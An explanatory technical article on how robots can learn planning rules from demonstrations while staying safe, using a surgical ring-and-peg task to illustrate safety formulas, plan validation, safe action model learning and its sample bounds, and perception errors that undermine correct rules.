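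They then wrote a safety formula. It forbade lava, and it forbade a wet robot to charge until it had visited the carpet or spent ten steps on empty ground. They enforced the formula in two ways:

- **After learning:** the system removes every path through the automaton that breaks the formula.
- **During learning:** the system labels each state with what the formula still requires there, such as drying off. It may merge two states only if their labels match.

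The labels prevent a state in which the robot is wet from merging with one in which it is dry. Watanabe and colleagues prove by induction that the result of merging is safe. The original tree is safe if all the demonstrations are, and no permitted merge can introduce an unsafe sequence.

Both methods produced safe automata even with the aggressive setting. Removing paths afterwards left a large automaton, with 13 states and 36 arrows, and distorted the learned preferences more than labelling did. The average error in the probabilities was $1.65 \times 10^{-3}$, compared with $7.42 \times 10^{-5}$ for labelling. In a further comparison with more demonstrations, labelling was again more accurate and gave smaller automata, but it took longer.

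These automata are safe only with respect to the formula, unlike a model that is safe because it keeps the strictest preconditions. The proof also assumes that the demonstrations are safe. If the camera wrongly reported a ring on a free peg, a recording could appear to show a forbidden move, and the induction would have no safe starting point.

### Checking one plan

A robot carries out one plan at a time, so it can check each plan just before using it. This requires no search because a program can start from the known scene, apply each action's effects in turn, and test the requirement in each state. A nine-step plan has only ten states to check.

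*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes such requirements in PDDL3, a version of the standard planning language that can restrict a whole plan. One constraint is that no block may ever be on top of a fragile block. A similar constraint for the ring task would be that no peg may ever hold two rings. The four-step plan above would break it at the last step, when the arm lets go. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) also uses guards, which are conditions that must be true immediately before a certain type of action. A guard that requires a peg to be free before each move to it would stop the plan at step 3, before the rings touch.

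Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check plans while a language model is still working them out. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the system has it put its current plan into a standard form and passes the plan to the validator VAL. There are three possible verdicts:

- The plan is unsafe, in which case the model receives the failing step and the reason.
- The plan is safe but doesn't reach the goal yet, so the model continues.
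- The plan is valid, and the system stops the model before it can change its mind.

Stopping early was useful because, in one of the five planning domains, 84% of the largest model's failed answers came after it had already found a valid plan. Across 500 problems, the checks raised this model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%. An ordinary planner solved all 500, so a team that already has symbolic rules for a similar task would do better to use a planner.

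In these benchmarks, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's precondition is false. A benchmark that used the learned ring rules as its reference would count a move to an occupied peg as safe. *SLoSa* (2026) separates precondition faults from safety faults by first checking the preconditions and then testing executable plans against separate safety constraints. A robot that plans with learned rules needs this separation because its plans always satisfy the preconditions it has learned, so only a requirement from another source can reveal a missing precondition.

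Checking plans one by one also reveals a faulty rule late. The robot may be halfway through an operation when a peg it needs is occupied and its next plan fails the check. A proof about the rules themselves would have exposed the fault before the operation began.

### A true theorem about a wrong model

All these proofs concern the states the model predicts. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the predicted states for a plan, and $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$ the states the robot really goes through. A proof shows that every $s_i$ satisfies the requirement. Every $t_i$ satisfies it too if $s_i$ and $t_i$ agree on all the facts the requirement mentions, but the proof gives no evidence that they do.

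Meli and Fiorini's learned rules include a false effect, which puts rings of every colour on a peg as soon as an arm moves there. From it, a solver could prove that the red ring is on the red peg after any arm moves there. This follows from the rules but isn't true of the real ring. A planner that relied on it could send an arm to the red ring and then to the red peg without closing the gripper, and mark the ring as delivered when it hadn't moved.

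A robot can act unsafely despite a safety proof if its rules predict a wrong effect, even if every precondition is correct. Suppose the rules contain "free" and predict that extraction always takes a ring off its peg. A solver can then prove that no plan includes a move to an occupied peg. But if the blue ring slips back during extraction, a robot that follows its plan without looking again will carry the red ring to an occupied peg. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, points out that a robot program can meet a correct specification and still act unsafely if an action's real effect differs from its modelled one.

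One remedy is to let the model predict several outcomes. Under the rules, extraction could either remove the ring or leave it in place. If the predicted outcomes include everything that can really happen, and a solver proves the requirement for all of them, then the requirement also holds for the robot. Watanabe and colleagues' proof uses the same principle, since every sequence their automaton accepts also satisfies the safety formula. However, some plans that would usually work no longer pass. The planner would have to check the peg after extraction before bringing the next ring.

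Obi and colleagues' system repeats its checks while the robot is moving. Before each action, it tests the guards against the observed scene instead of the predicted one. This would detect that the ring had slipped back, if the camera can see it.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

A solver checks only the requirements it is given. If nobody had written "never move to an occupied peg", the solver would not have checked for such a move, and the rule without "free" could have passed every other proof. Obi and colleagues describe this kind of verification as "structurally blind to everything else".

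*Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* describes a handwritten program for peg transfer that forbids placing a ring on an occupied peg, and suggests that such constraints could serve as safety requirements in real surgery. Verifying learned rules against such constraints requires less than comparing them with a complete reference set, because a surgeon may be able to list a few things that must never happen without being able to write full rules for the task.

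As with a search for collisions in a simulator, the requirement can be more general than the missing condition. "No peg may ever hold two rings" doesn't mention moves, but a solver checking it finds the same four-step plan. But the ring model has no fact for a collision, so a solver can't check "rings never collide" until somebody defines a collision using facts the model has.

Software can help people think of requirements. In Obi and colleagues' system, a language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user, and considers four kinds of harm for each. The system then matches the hazards with safety conditions that people have written. If a hazard has no match, the robot may not proceed until somebody writes a condition for it. In a test with 230 commands, the system approved none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands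 against constraints approved 26 and 39 of the unsafe ones. Even if the commands were independent and typical of real use, the system's true rate of approving unsafe commands could still be as high as about 3%. The test used spoken-style commands, not learned rules, but the same list of questions could prompt a team to consider what else might be on a peg.

Writing the requirement in logic can introduce a further error. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well language models turn programming problems into formal specifications. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only required the numbers not to be both even, which would accept 3 and 6. A program could be proved to meet that specification and still give wrong answers.

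A team can catch some of these errors by damaging the rules on purpose. If it deletes the condition "free" from a correct rule and the solver still finds no violation, either the requirement is too weak or the model can't reach a scene in which that condition matters. This works only for conditions the team already knows about.

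## What can be guaranteed when the rules are incomplete?

A team that never thinks of occupied pegs can't write a requirement about them, so it can't prove that the robot will avoid them. The robot can still avoid those pegs if it treats every fact that was true before all the successful moves as a condition, and drops a condition only after seeing the action succeed without it. If every demonstrated ring went to a free peg, "free" stays in the rule even though nobody has said that it matters. This method also makes the robot refuse many harmless actions.

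This approach is called safe action model (SAM) learning. Roni Stern and Brendan Juba set it out in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), for rules about particular objects such as the left arm and the red peg. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021), Juba, Le and Stern extended it to rules with variables, which apply to any arm and any peg. They designed it for tasks where failures are too serious for the robot to learn by trial and error.

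### Starting strict

To learn preconditions, the algorithm updates the strict boundary of the version space. It starts with every possible condition and drops each one that was false before a successful action. For effects, it starts with none and, after each demonstrated action, adds every fact that has just become true, because only the action could have changed it.

For the ring task, let $r$, $h$ and $f$ again stand for "the arm can reach the peg", "the arm holds a ring" and "the peg is free", and let $c$ stand for "the ring and the peg have the same colour". Two demonstrated moves are enough to drop the colour condition:

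| Demonstrated move | Facts true beforehand | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | every fact and its negation |
| red ring to a free red peg | $r, h, f, c$ | $r, h, f, c$ |
| blue ring to a free grey peg | $r, h, f$ | $r, h, f$ |

One of Meli and Fiorini's recordings showed a ring placed temporarily on a grey peg, so SAM learning could have dropped the colour requirement that their system kept. Further competent demonstrations would not change $\{r,h,f\}$. A robot using this rule never carries a ring to an occupied peg, but it also never moves an empty arm to a peg.

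Juba and colleagues describe their method as similar to ILP, with the basic laws of planning as background knowledge. Unlike Popper and ILASP, which prefer short rules, it prefers long ones.

### What "safe" means and why it holds

Let $M$ be the real action model and $M'$ the learned one. The learned model is safe if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathrm{pre}_{M'}(a) \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\mathrm{pre}_{M}(a) \subseteq s \;\text{ and }\; a_{M'}(s) = a_{M}(s)\big)$$

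Here $a_M(s)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ under model $M$. A learned model is safe if every action it allows in a state is really possible there and has exactly the result the model predicts. Any plan made with a safe model therefore runs to the end and passes through the predicted states.

The proof of safety shows that two statements stay true after every demonstration:

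$$\mathrm{pre}_{M}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}_{M'}(a), \qquad \mathrm{eff}_{M'}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{eff}_{M}(a)$$

The learned conditions always include all the real ones, and every learned effect is real. Both statements are true at the start, when the model has every possible condition and no effects. They stay true because the algorithm drops a condition only after the action has succeeded without it, and adds an effect only after the action has produced it.

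The model therefore allows only possible actions. Effects that the learner never saw don't make the model's predictions wrong either. Suppose that moving to a peg also switches on a lamp above the board, and that the lamp was already on before every demonstrated move. The learner never saw it come on, so the lamp is missing from the learned effects. But "the lamp is on" was true before every move, so it is still among the conditions. The model allows the move only when the lamp is on, and correctly predicts that it will stay on. The same argument covers every unobserved effect, because if the fact had been false before even one demonstrated move, the learner would have seen it become true.

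The proof doesn't depend on why a move is forbidden. The condition "free" is a precaution rather than a physical limit, but the learner keeps it as long as the demonstrators always respected it. The learner would also keep a precaution that surgeons always take but can't put into words, if the vocabulary can express it. However, a single demonstration that carelessly ignored a precaution would permanently remove it from the learned rules.

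A safe model also makes formal proofs more useful, because the states that the rules predict are the states the robot really goes through (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*). So if a planner enforces an ordinary safety requirement, the requirement also holds when the robot acts. A team still has to write such requirements. A safe model can correctly predict that a plan will leave a ring on the board, and the planner will use that plan unless a requirement forbids that result.

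### The price is refused tasks

Peg transfer rarely requires an empty arm to visit a peg, so refusing such moves does little harm. Other leftover conditions can do more harm. Suppose that every demonstration started with all the rings on grey pegs. The learner then keeps "the ring is on a grey peg" as a condition for pulling a ring off. If a blue ring sits on the red peg, then under the learned rules the robot can neither carry the red ring there nor remove the blue ring, so it finds no plan for a task that a person could solve in nine steps.

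Juba and colleagues prove that no safe method could refuse fewer actions given the same demonstrations. Every condition that remains is required in some model that fits all the demonstrations, so a learner that dropped one would be guessing. The robot can refuse fewer actions only if it gets more information, from more varied demonstrations or from a teacher's answers.

A refusal usually comes at a good time, before the arms have moved, because that is when the planner looks for a plan. But if a ring falls and the robot has to replan halfway through, it may have no permitted way to continue.

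### How many demonstrations make refusals rare?

Suppose that tasks come from some fixed source, and that each demonstration solves one task from it. Let $N$ be the number of ways to apply the predicates to the parameters of the actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new tasks that the learned model can't solve is at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of demonstrations is

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2N\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

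Juba and colleagues illustrate this with a truck that carries packages between locations. The predicates are `at`, for a truck at a location, and `on`, for a package on a truck. There are three actions, and each cell shows how many ways a predicate fits an action:

| | move (truck, from, to) | load (package, truck, location) | unload (package, truck, location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `at` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
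| `on` | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The predicate `at` fits a move in two ways, because the truck can be at the starting point or at the destination. The predicate `on` doesn't fit at all, because a move has no package among its parameters. The cells add up to $N = 6$. With 5% for both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the bound is

$$20\,(12 \times 1.0986 + 2.996) \approx 323.6,$$

or 324 demonstrations. The rules for loading in the same example also use `at` for packages. Counting that as a third predicate would raise $N$ to 8 and the number of demonstrations to 412.

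The formula comes from counting models. Each of the six facts can appear unchanged, negated or not at all in the preconditions, and likewise in the effects, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models. If a model is too strict for more than 5% of the demonstrations that the source produces, the chance that it fits 324 of them is at most $0.95^{324}$, or about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying this by the number of models gives about 3%, which is within the 5% allowed.

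This is the standard bound for learning from examples, with $3^{2N}$ as the number of hypotheses, but here it limits only refusals. Safety doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, and it holds even before the first one, when the robot refuses everything. If a team stops at ten demonstrations instead of 324, the robot may refuse more tasks, but it won't have more collisions.

The bound still doesn't cover situations unlike the examples. With a safe model, however, an unfamiliar situation leads to a refusal instead of a collision, provided the vocabulary can express what is unfamiliar about it.

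In experiments, SAM needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound suggests. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 standard planning domains and stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the real one. One demonstration was enough in 11 domains, and two were enough in the twelfth, which is about parking cars. The safety guarantee did not require extra data. FAMA, which has no such guarantee, never needed fewer actions than SAM and sometimes needed many more, as in one domain where it needed 52 actions and SAM needed 16.

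The gap between 324 and two has several causes. The bound has to hold for any source of tasks, including very unhelpful ones. A single demonstration can contain dozens of actions. The irrelevant facts in these puzzles also change often, so unnecessary conditions drop out quickly.

Ring demonstrations help less, because competent moves give the learner no reason to drop the condition "holds a ring". According to the 2017 paper, no finite number of demonstrations guarantees the exact model, because an action may appear in too few kinds of state. The bound on refusals still holds, since it covers only tasks like the demonstrated ones, which don't require an empty arm to visit a peg. The experimenters could tell when the learned model was complete only because they already had the true model.

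### What the proof assumes

The guarantee rests on five assumptions, and each could fail in the ring task:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The vocabulary contains every fact that matters | The other arm is in the way, and no predicate records this |
| The learner sees every fact correctly | The camera misses a ring |
| An action always has the same effects | A ring sometimes slips back during extraction |
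| A precondition is a list of facts joined by "and" | A peg can take a ring if it is free or tall enough for two |
| An action's parameters stand for different objects | An arm lifts a ring and puts it back on the same peg |

Even the condition that a peg is "free" can be learned only if the vocabulary allows it. The 2021 algorithm considers only facts about an action's own parameters. In Meli and Fiorini's vocabulary, occupancy is a relation between a ring and a peg, but a move to a peg has no parameter for a ring that might already be there. The learner therefore could not express "no ring is on this peg", so the rule would lack that condition and the robot could collide despite the proof.

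A person therefore has to supply `free` as a property of the peg. This takes less insight than knowing the rule, because they could define "nothing is on it" for every object on the board without knowing which actions depend on it. The 2017 version doesn't have this problem, because it considers facts about all the objects for each specific action, but it has to learn the left arm's moves to the red peg separately from its moves to the blue one.

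Juba and colleagues show how to relax the last two assumptions. The learner can handle conditions with "or" if a person limits the number of alternatives, though it then needs more demonstrations. When two parameters stand for the same object, an observed change may not show which parameter the effect belongs to. An extended version of the learner allows the action only where the result is the same whichever parameter it is.

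### Numbers and conditional effects

Some conditions are about quantities, such as how far an arm can reach. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) keeps the strict approach for these. If demonstrated moves covered distances of 3, 5 and 9 centimetres, the learned rule allows only distances from 3 to 9 centimetres. With several quantities, the permitted region is the smallest convex shape that contains all the demonstrated values.

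The N-SAM algorithm forbids an action entirely until it has seen enough examples. For $n$ quantities, it needs $n+1$ examples that don't all lie in a flat slice of the space. For an arm position with three coordinates, that means four positions that are not all in one plane. An improved version allows an action in at least some states after a single example. Both versions are safe only if the calculation has no rounding errors.

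An action may also have an effect only under certain conditions. In an example from the 2024 paper by Mordoch and colleagues, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The number of demonstrations needed to learn such effects safely can grow exponentially with the number of facts, unless a person limits how many facts a condition may contain.

Their algorithm permits an action only where the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose opening the gripper leaves a ring on a peg only under some condition, and two candidates for that condition fit the demonstrations, "the arm is at the peg" and "the arm is low". The robot may open its gripper when both are true, because the ring will certainly end up on the peg, or when neither is true, because it certainly won't. If only one is true, the robot may open its gripper only if the ring is already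 on the peg.

### Actions with uncertain results

If a ring sometimes slips back during extraction, no model with fixed effects can predict every result. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, describe an algorithm called SAM+ that learns a range for the probability of each effect. If an effect followed $k$ of the $n$ attempts in which it could have appeared, the range is

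$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) applies this to a robot that fetches coffee in the rain. The robot leaves the office three times without an umbrella and gets wet once. With $\delta = 0.1$, the estimated chance of getting wet is $0.33 \pm 0.71$, which doesn't rule out any probability from 0 to 1. With a hundred times as much data, the margin shrinks to 0.07.

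If an effect has never appeared in $n$ trials, the upper limit on its probability is $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For example, a ring that has not slipped in 300 extractions might still slip in up to 0.8% of extractions. This limit resembles the rule of three for tests that all pass.

The guarantee is weaker than in the deterministic case. With high probability, the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and a plan made with the model reaches the goal almost as often as the demonstrators did, or more often. If the demonstrators often failed, the robot could often fail too without violating the guarantee.

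SAM+ treats an action's effects as independent of each other, but some effects occur together. When an arm drops a ring, for example, the ring leaves the gripper and lands on the board. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) removes the independence assumption for actions with a small number of possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of facts. Its algorithm still permits actions only in states where the learned model is accurate.

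The two arms can also act at the same time, for instance during a handover. In *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, Mordoch, Karat and colleagues extend safe learning to several agents that act together.

### Facts that the learner sees only sometimes

A robot's arm often blocks the camera's view of a peg, so the recording lacks some facts. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) allows for missing facts, as long as the recorded ones are correct. The paper's simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, uses a fact only if it is visible both before and after an action.

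To drop a condition safely, the learner needs to see the relevant fact both before and after the move. If a move succeeded while the peg's lamp was off, the move doesn't require the lamp to be on. But if the camera couldn't see the lamp afterwards, the learner doesn't know whether the move switches it on. Dropping the condition would let the robot make the move with the lamp off and then predict the wrong state. The proof that unseen effects do no harm relies on keeping the condition.

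If the chance of seeing a relevant fact both before and after an action is at least $\eta$, the required number of demonstrations is the earlier bound divided by $\eta$. In a simulated ferry task, PI-SAM needed 42 recorded actions to learn the preconditions when each fact was visible 30% of the time, and 355 when that fell to 10%. The original algorithm needed four when every fact was visible. If a fact is always hidden, no safe model can allow any action, because any action might depend on that fact.

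Le and colleagues compared PI-SAM with FAMA on ten planning domains. PI-SAM never allowed an impossible action, as the theory requires. FAMA's precision for preconditions fell as low as 0.77, meaning that nearly a quarter of the actions it allowed in that case were impossible. PI-SAM usually allowed about as many of the possible actions as FAMA, though FAMA sometimes allowed more when few facts were visible.

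### Planning with every model that still fits

Instead of choosing one model, a planner can keep all the models that fit and ask how many of them a plan would work in. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, give each model $D_i$ a probability and define the robustness of a plan $\pi$ as

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ works in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

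In the ring task, a refused move to an unreachable peg left four possible preconditions, $\{r\}$, $\{r,h\}$, $\{r,f\}$ and $\{r,h,f\}$. With a weight of 1/4 for each, single moves score as follows:

| Move | Preconditions that allow it | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| held ring to a free peg | all four | 1 |
| held ring to an occupied peg | $\{r\}$, $\{r,h\}$ | 1/2 |
| empty arm to a free peg | $\{r\}$, $\{r,f\}$ | 1/2 |
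| empty arm to an occupied peg | $\{r\}$ | 1/4 |
| any move to an unreachable peg | none | 0 |

A collision and a harmless move both score 1/2, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. It measures how well the demonstrations establish whether an action is allowed, and they don't establish this for either one.

A score of 1/2 also doesn't mean the move would go wrong half the time. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a gripper that may have a fault. A faulty gripper can't lift any heavy ball and a working one can lift them all, so trying again after a failure won't help. Likewise, a plan with ten moves to occupied pegs scores 1/2 rather than $(1/2)^{10}$, because either all ten moves are acceptable or none are.

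When a blue ring is on the red peg, the four-step plan that carries the red ring straight there scores 1/2. The nine-step plan first moves the blue ring to a grey peg. Each time it moves a ring to a peg, the ring is held and the peg is free, so both moves satisfy all four preconditions. A planner that looks for the most robust plan will therefore choose the longer one.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action with a false precondition does nothing and the plan continues. This is reasonable when a gripper fails to lift a ball, but not when an arm collides with something. If the nine-step plan began with a pointless move of an empty arm to the occupied peg, its score would still be 1, because the forbidden move is assumed to change nothing. For surgery, a plan should count as a failure in every model that forbids any of its steps.

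With full observation, the safe model allows exactly the single steps that score 1, because the strictest precondition is one of the four. With missing observations, planning across all the models can achieve more than any single set of rules. For example, the camera might lose sight of a ring while the arm opens its gripper and backs away, and the ring might be on the peg when the view returns. The learner can't tell which of the two actions put it there, but a plan that includes both in the same order gives the right result either way. Le and colleagues built a second algorithm, EPI-SAM, on this idea. They prove that its plans are safe and that it can solve every problem that any other safe method can.

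### When to act, ask or refuse

A cautious robot could act when a step scores 1, refuse when it scores 0, and ask a teacher about anything in between. If no teacher is available, it should refuse the in-between steps too and look for another plan. Scores of 1 and 0 don't depend on how the weights are divided among the models. If every remaining model allows a step, it scores 1, and the step really is allowed as long as one of those models is true.

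Asking about every uncertain step could become tiresome, so a team might let the robot act on a high enough score. If a collision is as bad as $c$ questions, acting without asking is worthwhile only if

$$(1-R)\,c < 1$$

For a collision as bad as 1,000 questions, $R$ would have to be above 0.999. That would require very accurate weights.

When the learner keeps the strictest rule, only a "yes" from the teacher lets the robot make more moves. If the teacher says that an empty arm may move to a free peg, the learner drops "holds a ring" and arrives at the true rule. If the teacher says that a ring may not go to an occupied peg, the permitted moves stay the same, because the rule already required a free peg. The "no" still saves the robot from asking about occupied pegs again. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for numeric conditions in *Online Learning of Numeric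 Action Models for Planning*, where failed actions don't change what a safe model can allow.

The NOAM system keeps a safe model and an optimistic one. It first looks for a plan with the safe model. If there is none, it tries a plan from the optimistic model, and if that fails too, it explores. After fewer than 100 practice problems, it could solve most of the test problems in nine simulated domains. NOAM can try plans that might fail because a failed action in these domains changes nothing.

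A surgical robot could keep NOAM's order, with the safe model first and the optimistic model second, but ask a teacher about uncertain actions instead of trying them. Suppose that a blue ring is on the red peg and no demonstrator has ever pulled a ring off a coloured peg. The robot finds no plan with the safe model. Using the optimistic model, it proposes carrying the red ring straight to the occupied peg, and the teacher says no. It then proposes pulling the blue ring off first, and the teacher says yes. If nothing else is in doubt, the robot can now do the task after asking two questions, and it has not collided with anything.

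Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) use disagreement in the opposite way in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*. Their system, OHCAM, chooses the actions for which the remaining models' predictions differ most, because it learns the most from them. In their example, a robot learns that wiping a plate with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier, and that wiping may knock a drink can off the plate. They also tested the system on two tasks with a real Kinova arm.

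Choosing experiments on which the models disagree is an efficient way to learn about plates. In the ring task, though, the four models are evenly split over moving a held ring to an occupied peg, so the same strategy could choose a collision as the next experiment. The robot should therefore use disagreement to decide which questions to ask rather than which actions to try.

### Where would the weights come from?

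Nguyen and colleagues let a person set a weight for each condition that an action might have, with 1/2 as the default. In the ring task, if $w_f$ is the weight on "free is required", the robustness of moving a held ring to an occupied peg is

$$R = 1 - w_f$$

The calculation returns the weight that someone put in. Someone who has never thought about occupied pegs has no basis for choosing that weight, and anyone who thinks "free" is very likely to be required could add the condition to the rule instead.

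Ordinary demonstrations can't correct the weights, because all four preconditions allow every demonstrated move. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal.

A preference for simple rules would replace the arbitrary default with a principle, but it makes the collision look safer. Jewett and colleagues multiply a model's weight by a factor $\alpha$ for each condition it contains, and choose $\alpha$ so that complex models lose weight. Applying this to the four preconditions gives the move to an occupied peg a robustness of

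$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 0.67, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.91. The score based on message length would instead favour $\{r,h,f\}$ and make the same move look dangerous. Both are reasonable principles of learning, and the demonstrations can't be used to choose between them.

The score also depends on how the vocabulary is written, even if the robot and the pegs stay the same. Suppose the vocabulary contains both `free` and `uncovered`, which are always true of the same pegs. The move to an occupied peg is then acceptable only if neither condition is required. With the default weight of 1/2 for each, the move scores 1/4, whereas it would score 1/2 if the vocabulary contained only one of them.

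Small changes in the weights can change a plan's score a lot. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first reaches the goal unless it has a certain precondition, which is false in this case, and the second may or may not reach the goal by itself. With equal weights, a plan that takes both actions scores 0.75. If a person puts the chance that the first action has the precondition at 90%, the score falls to 0.55. If taking an action whose precondition is false ruined the whole plan, as a collision might, the score would be 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 with the person's estimate.

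None of these weights covers a condition that the vocabulary can't express. In *Domain Concretization from Examples*, Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020) look for signs of such conditions in demonstrations that seem longer than necessary. In their packing task, a robot doesn't know that some items are fragile. A teacher stacks the second item on the first but opens a new box for the third, so the demonstration takes eight actions instead of seven. The robot concludes that its model is incomplete and generates candidate models that contain a new, unnamed predicate. It then looks for a plan that works in as many of these models as possible.

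The method assumes that demonstrators always take the shortest acceptable route. Like the other methods that learn from detours, it can detect a gap only if the missing fact affected a demonstration. For example, the ring robot could infer that something had prevented a move if a demonstrator once waited for the other arm to get out of the way. Without such a demonstration, a plan could score 1 across all the models on the robot's list and still make the arms collide.

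## What can still go wrong when the rules are right?

Suppose the ring robot has the correct rule, that an arm may move to a peg only if the peg is reachable and free. Somebody reaches over the board to pick up a dropped ring. The red peg is still reachable and free, so the rule allows an arm to move there, and the arm hits the person's hand.

The rule can't account for the hand because Meli and Fiorini's vocabulary describes only arms, grippers, rings and pegs. A correct rule can also lead to a collision if the camera wrongly reports that a peg is free, or if the arm hits something on its way to a free peg.

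### A hand that no predicate mentions

Let $g(w)$ be the facts that the grounding software reports for a real situation $w$. Take two situations that differ only in that $w_1$ has a hand above the board and $w_2$ doesn't. With no predicate for hands, $g(w_1) = g(w_2)$, so for every precondition $p$

$$p \subseteq g(w_1) \iff p \subseteq g(w_2).$$

Any rule in this vocabulary must either allow the move in both situations or forbid it in both.

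The checks on the rules also miss anything the robot's predicates can't describe, such as a hand on the board. A tester could try every combination of those predicates without ever putting a hand there, and a proof about every state in the model wouldn't cover that situation. Safe action models don't help either, because they can keep only conditions that the predicates can express.

The team could discover the gap if a person stopped the robot or a force sensor registered contact, but the arm may already have hit somebody's hand by then. The new example would reveal the gap because it would contradict an earlier success with the same facts.

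Adding a predicate for hands fixes this case but not the next one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can think of further conditions. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a part of his 1980 paper on the subject, McCarthy imagines giving someone an old puzzle about ferrying six people across a river. The person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. When the puzzle-setter rules that out, the person suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

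McCarthy replaced the list of exceptions with a general rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that nothing does unless its facts imply otherwise. This assumption is justified in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant, but McCarthy points out that it is only a conjecture on a real river bank. He also doubts that probabilities would help, since people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of obstacles such as sea monsters.

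McCarthy's *Circumscription*, the 1996 web edition of the same paper, mentions that a cautious program could look for more facts before it carries out its plan. For the ring robot, this might mean a catch-all condition:

```
may_move(Arm, Peg) :- reachable(Arm, Peg), free(Peg), clear(board).
```

Here `clear(board)` would be true only if the depth camera shows nothing except arms, rings, pegs and the base, each roughly where the software expects it. A hand, a sleeve or a dropped screwdriver would make it false, without anyone having to list them. The condition would still miss problems that don't appear in a depth image, such as a worn cable inside the arm. The team would also have to find out how often reflections stop the robot unnecessarily.

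### When a millimetre changes a fact

Even a complete vocabulary is only as good as the measurements behind it. Meli and Fiorini's software counts a ring as on a peg if its centre is lower than the peg's tip and less than one ring radius away from it. Suppose the radius is 10 mm and the blue ring sits slightly askew on the red peg, with its centre 5 mm to the side of the tip and 8 mm below it. The distance is

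$$\sqrt{5^2 + 8^2} \approx 9.4 \text{ mm},$$

so the ring is on the peg. If the camera places the centre 1 mm too low, the distance becomes 10.3 mm and the ring no longer counts as being on the peg. The peg is now "free", and the correct rule lets the other ring go there. The formula measures from the tip, so it also works only for short pegs. A ring that slid more than one radius down a tall peg would never count as being on it.

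How often this happens depends on how close the true distance $d$ is to the threshold $r$. If errors in the measured distance follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of missing the ring is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ mm, it is 27% at a true distance of 9.4 mm but only 0.1% at 7 mm. A test with neatly placed rings would therefore hardly ever show the problem.

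Raising the threshold to 12 mm cuts the 27% to about 0.5%. But the robot uses the same fact to decide whether it has delivered a ring, and a wider threshold makes it more likely to count a ring that missed the peg as delivered. A cautious team would use two thresholds. The robot could treat a peg as free only if no ring is within 12 mm of the tip, and a ring as delivered only if it is within 8 mm.

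The gripper has a similar problem. It counts as closed below an angle of π/8, or 22.5 degrees. If it held a thick ring at 23 degrees, it would count as open, and the constraint that stops a closed gripper from moving to another ring wouldn't apply.

Sometimes there is no measurement, for example when an arm hides the blue ring from the camera. The program then has no ring on record for the red peg and permits the move, because it can't distinguish a peg observed to be bare from one hidden from view. The team could fix this by defining `free` as "the camera has just detected the bare tip of this peg", so that the robot waits when the view is blocked.

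### Planning with facts that may be false

Instead of deciding whether each fact is true and then planning as if it were certain, a robot can plan for several possible scenes at once. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a system for household robots, RoVLaP, that works as follows:

1. For each fact, the system asks a vision-language model whether it is true and reads off the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null", which means there isn't enough evidence. If "null" is the likeliest, the fact gets a probability of 50%.
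2. It combines this with its earlier estimate, so that consistent answers from several images make it more confident.
3. It lists possible states of the whole scene, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\theta$.
4. A planner looks for a single plan that reaches the goal from every state on the list.
5. The robot replans if the next action looks unsafe, if new images make the listed states improbable, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal.

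Suppose the system assigns an 80% probability to the red peg being free and has no uncertainty about anything else. With $\theta = 0.75$, the list contains only the state in which the peg is free, and the robot takes the red ring straight to the peg. With $\theta = 0.9$, the list must also include the state in which the peg is occupied, so the planner can't choose that plan.

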